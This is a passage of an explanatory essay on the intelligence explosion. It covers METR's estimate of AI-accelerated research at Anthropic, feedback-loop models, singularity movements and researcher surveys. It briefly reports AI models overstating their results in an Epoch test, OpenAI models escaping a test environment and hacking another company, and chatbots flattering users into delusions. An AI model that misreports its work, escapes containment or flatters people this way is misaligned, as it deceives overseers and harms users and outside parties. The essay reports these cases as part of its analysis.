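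The figure is more plausible than it looks next to METR's estimate of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that speed-up, which is four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of ten.

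The amount of code Anthropic produces provides a little support for this. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, points out that eight times the code isn't eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, his models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. That condition is doubtful, since AI tends to write long code.

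### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The loss of the bottleneck details is particularly unfortunate because METR also reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and readers can't check that finding.

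Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company's safety policy sets that threshold at roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. On 10 November, in an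 amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

The public evidence alone shows that Anthropic has probably sped up, but not by how much. METR's judgment still deserves some weight because METR also saw the evidence that isn't public, and its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

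### Why faster progress doesn't show that r exceeds 1

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. We can't tell from METR's figures whether it will compound.

AI is now taking over work that people used to do, which raises research effort quickly whatever the value of r. Suppose r is 0.5 and λ is 1, and AI suddenly makes total research effort ten times as large, but its contribution then stops growing. Progress is at first ten times as fast as before. By the time the software has doubled, each further improvement takes four times the effort, so progress is only 2.5 times as fast. After another doubling it is about 0.6 times as fast, slower than before AI started to help. Somebody who measured progress only in the early months would see a large acceleration,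 even though progress was bound to slow down.

In reality, the help from AI keeps increasing, which can hide the diminishing returns for years. If progress still speeds up once little human work is left to automate, without a faster supply of chips, r must be high enough. Until then, researchers can only try to estimate r by comparing research effort with the resulting progress, and Anthropic has redacted some of the data they would need.

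In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated from public data that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He links to a model by the economist Cheryl Wu and her colleagues, which breaks the loop into steps and multiplies their strengths together. For example, if AI that is 10% better raises research effort by 5%, and 5% more effort produces AI that is 2% better, then each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before, and the loop would have to be five times stronger to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a back-of-the-envelope calculation which suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

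Naam also argued that the data showed no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, has badly weakened that argument. It weakens his estimate of the loop much less, because a weak loop is compatible with a temporary burst of progress, as the example shows. But a calculation based on today's AI may not apply to AI that does all the research. Naam himself says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that we need better data.

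### Can AI have the ideas?

Everything so far assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all of the research. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI can invent one.

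METR similarly judged that AI at Anthropic cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people confuse handing a task to AI with automating it, and automating tasks with automating a whole process. He adds that none of these guarantees faster progress. He points to software engineering as a precedent. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but they still need engineers and release new features only moderately faster. He expects the same of research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between, which is hard to specify.

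Anthropic has published a chart of how far it has automated its research, and the highest level of automation is still at 0%. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, extrapolates from the lower levels that Claude could be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Narayanan's precedent is a serious reason to doubt such dates, but it comes from firms where customers, managers and regulators all slow things down. An AI company improving its own models has fewer such constraints.

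The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be closer to Narayanan's view. For a year and a half he argued that AI models were much less useful at work than they seemed because they lacked basic abilities to learn, and he still thinks it is naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office jobs. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he announced that he had changed his mind about the pace of AI progress and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared a week later. In his reply to critics, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stands by his forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

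AI's work in mathematics is good evidence that it can have original ideas, and a reason to be cautious about treating Epoch's result as a lasting limit. But Pinker's point about testing applies to AI research too. Finding out whether an idea for training AI works may take a large training run, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one. That makes it important to choose the right experiments, and today's models still seem weak at this.

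### The wider economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether computing could make the growth of the whole economy accelerate without limit. In his model, this depends on how easily people and firms can substitute computing for ordinary goods and labour. If they can do so readily, the fast-growing information sector takes up an ever larger share of the economy and raises the economy's growth rate. Otherwise, the slow-growing sectors come to dominate.

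Nordhaus therefore checked whether productivity growth was speeding up, capital was taking a rising share of income, and information technology was making up a growing part of all capital. He found that capital's share was rising, but most of the tests came out negative. If the trends of the time continued, the economy would take about a century to reach the critical values.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, argues that growth can stay at ordinary rates even with extensive automation, because it is limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve. Since people need only so much food, farming shrank to a small share of the economy as it became much more productive during the twentieth century. Similarly, as machines do more things cheaply, more of our spending goes to what they can't do. In one version of the model,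 machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and the economy still grows at a constant rate.

The same reasoning applies to research and supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. It no longer applies if machines take over every step, and the paper includes cases in which complete automation produces explosive growth. The argument is therefore strongest against those who expect explosive growth while people still do some essential part of the work.

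American productivity growth has not accelerated sharply yet. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour doubles every 33 years. These figures are poor evidence about AI companies, which employ a tiny fraction of the workforce. Businesses also need time to reorganize around new technology. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, mostly because they first had to rebuild their factories.

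## r/singularity and other communities built on the idea

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to extermination. Believing that one will happen doesn't settle which outcome would follow, so believers have founded movements with opposite aims. Some want the singularity sooner and others want to delay or prevent it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has belonged to both camps.

### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

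Yudkowsky was twenty when he published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its official purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At first Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the singularity, as Hagey (2025) recounts in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*.

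Eliezer Yudkowsky had assumed that a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. By 2001 he had noticed that its builders might have to make it friendly on purpose, and he wrote at length about how to do so, but he didn't slow down. He changed his mind in late 2002, as he describes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He asked what his 1997 AI proposals would have done, and concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. The only safe course had been to say "I'm not ready", which he says makes an AI researcher lose a great deal of status.

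Optimists and pessimists still disagree about whether intelligence brings good values with it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that rationality and morality are independent. People who accept the thesis have reason to fear a machine that optimists would hurry to build.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000, a few months before the institute existed. The essay grew out of a conversation with Kurzweil. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could make them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Yudkowsky's institute instead set out to learn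 how to build a safe machine before somebody else built an unsafe one.

In December 2012 the institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to a company called Singularity University, and agreed to change its own name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organizations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) said that its mission remained the same, and that researchers had told it they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The institute had changed its aim about ten years earlier.

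Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to Joy's position. On 16 September 2025 he and MIRI's Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

The investor Peter Thiel helped fund the institute from 2005 until 2015. But the day before the book came out, he told a private audience that the Antichrist of our century is a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate activist] or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. Yudkowsky helped start the AI race he now wants to stop. Hagey reports that he inspired one of the founders of the AI company DeepMind and helped connect the company with Thiel.

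### The optimists

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, started Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research center in Silicon Valley. It teaches executives and entrepreneurs how to use technologies that are improving exponentially, and doesn't grant ordinary degrees. This fits Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which progress is fast but people can prepare for it and profit from it. Training business leaders would make little sense if the singularity were an explosion that might be over within months.

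Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is more combative. It emerged on Twitter in 2022, and its name mocks effective altruism, a charitable movement that many people in AI safety belong to. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos. He and his allies argue that life and markets have a physical tendency to get better at capturing and using energy, and that the growth of intelligence continues it. They therefore think it would be futile to slow AI down, and that trying would delay cures and wealth and leave power with the few organizations that governments allowed to continue.

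The argument from physics is weak because even if nature favors systems that use more energy, those systems aren't necessarily good for people. The argument about power is better and doesn't depend on physics, but it supports spreading the technology widely more than building it quickly.

Some accelerationists now favor a slower pace. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that developing AI slowly makes progress smoother, and therefore faster in the end.

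### r/singularity and its offshoot

The largest of these communities is r/singularity, a forum on Reddit. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, an entry in a directory of online communities, gives it roughly 4 million members. Most joined after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Every year members post their predicted dates for AGI, superintelligence and the singularity. Many hope for an end to ageing and to compulsory work, or for virtual worlds they can't tell from reality. Joining takes one click, though, so not every member necessarily believes a singularity is coming.

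There is little systematic research on r/singularity. The closest study, *Tweeting AI* (2017), covers posts about AI by 5,382 Reddit users but doesn't focus on that forum, and it predates ChatGPT by five years. It found Reddit users more optimistic about AI than Twitter users. Of each user's 100 most recent posts, an average of 44% were about life and politics and 25% were about training neural networks and intelligence.

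This suggests that discussions of AI attract people already interested in the technology. But data from a single point in time can't show whether people were interested before they joined the forum. To find out whether r/singularity changes beliefs, researchers would have to follow people from before they joined and compare them with similar people who never joined.

A forum's mood can also change because members leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that half of a forum's 100 members are optimists, and 20 of them leave to start their own forum. The optimists' share of the original forum falls from 50% to 37.5%, while the new forum starts with only optimists. Something like this seems to have happened on Reddit. Latin Times reports that r/accelerate began as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to more sceptical forums, including r/singularity.

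In 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate announced that they had quietly banned more than 100 people. These users believed that they had made an incredible discovery, or had "created a god or become a god", according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. One moderator blamed chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines". ("Glazing" is slang for excessive flattery.)

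A moderator can't diagnose anyone from posts, but if this one was right, the users formed their beliefs in long conversations with chatbots and then looked for a forum where people might listen. That would be evidence that r/accelerate attracts people with such beliefs rather than creating them.

### Altman's singularity

The heads of AI companies now use the word "singularity" too. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era* (Mullick, 2026) reported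 that experts were divided over his claim.

Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that by 6 December Altman was saying only that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, this places the singularity further away than his earlier statements did.

ABC News explained Altman's July claim as meaning that AI can now improve itself. If a partly automated feedback loop is enough for a singularity, he is right. But this definition leaves out two parts of Vinge's idea, a greater-than-human mind and a future that people can't predict. Among its many forecasts, Altman's essay said that 2026 would bring systems that could work out new insights, which it did, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. If Altman could predict life in the 2030s, the point at which Vinge thought prediction would fail can't have been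 very close.

Vinge described progress without superhuman minds as "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling quoted the passage in a 2004 talk, *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole*, and thought it described the world of 2004 very well. The phrase also fits much of Altman's gentle singularity, although Altman adds that nobody knows how far beyond human intelligence AI can go.

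In December, Altman came closer to Vinge's meaning. He said it is hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do. He therefore thought governments would have to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions". A cap that achieved this would prevent the singularity in Vinge's sense. Altman, who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", admitted he found the need for a cap hard to accept.

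### What researchers call it, and what they expect

Many researchers prefer to talk about AGI, partly because "singularity" has come to mean too many things. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) distinguishes a usually dystopian scenario, in which machines overtake people, from a usually utopian one, in which people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves. When MIRI dropped the word from its name in 2013, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* thought it had "pretty much lost its meaning".

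AGI is hard to define too, but the term refers to an ability that researchers can try to test. It doesn't specify what happens after AGI is built, so someone can expect AGI without expecting an intelligence explosion.

The word "singularity" has some defenders. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who said, "I do think that though it is mocked, the term singularity is good." The researcher used the term much as Vinge did, to mean an event horizon beyond which no one can see the results of very fast self-improvement.

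Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it would follow naturally from that automation, although they disagreed widely about its timing and speed. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

We can't infer from these numbers how common such views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 accepted. Many were recruited because they already worked on self-improving AI or had written about it, and ten were found through recommendations and professional contacts. The gap between companies and universities is hard to interpret for the same reason as the opinions on Reddit. Company researchers may believe in an intelligence explosion because they see the newest models first, or they may have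 joined those companies because they already believed in it, and they also tend to own shares in them.

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It asked some of them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly over half gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. So many researchers already took the idea seriously before the evidence of 2026, but it was far from a consensus. The question was also premised on AI being able to do nearly all the research, which Narayanan and others doubt.

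### "The Rapture of the Nerds"

The most common insult is that the singularity is a religion. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and an escapist distraction from problems such as poverty and climate change. The idea resembles a religion in that believers expect a higher intelligence to arrive within their lifetimes, end history as we know it, and bring either eternal life or destruction.

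Sterling called the singularity "an end-of-history notion" that had begun to look dated. He made fun of believers who saw no need to persuade voters or raise money because they thought a smooth line on a graph meant they would soon be superhuman. More recently, the computer scientist Newport made a similar criticism in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, urging AI companies to make useful products "instead of summoning an AI messiah".

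A belief can resemble religion and still be true. Hoping to live forever doesn't affect whether AI research speeds itself up. Kurzweil says his forecasts come from data about computing, which critics have checked.

The charge is a reason not to take believers' word that a singularity is coming. Someone who longs for it, or dreads it, may see signs of it everywhere, and a prediction that it will arrive within the predictor's own lifetime deserves particular suspicion. But Sterling's picture of passive believers doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who gave up his original plan and has spent two decades trying to prevent the disaster he expects.

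In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far. He argues against dismissing people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, since they include AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records. Their credentials are a good reason not to call them charlatans, but weak evidence for their prediction, since other well-informed people disagree with them. The suspicion of wishful thinking is strongest for their claims about speed, which also have the least evidence.

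### Is the explosion the wrong thing to worry about?

The economics blogger Noah Smith calls Vinge possibly his favorite science-fiction author, but he increasingly doubts that AI safety should focus on Vinge's subject. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to stop it. In another post, he observed that not much had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion", and that people still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck.

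He is more worried about engineered diseases. In Smith and Naam (2026), *AI biosecurity*, published on 4 December, he calls AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing our species. Natural viruses kill by accident as they reproduce, but a person using AI could design one to kill, and the recent wave of cyberattacks suggests that plenty of people would be willing to try. Such an attack needs a capable model and a malicious user, but the model doesn't have to be able to improve itself, so the danger would remain even if every feedback loop in AI research stopped.

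Smith is right that safety policy shouldn't wait until the argument about an intelligence explosion is settled. But the argument still matters, because faster progress would give defenders less time to prepare, and measures against engineered viruses wouldn't help control a superintelligence. Checking orders for synthetic DNA is worthwhile however fast AI improves, while the case for limiting how much AI research machines may do depends much more on whether an explosion is possible.
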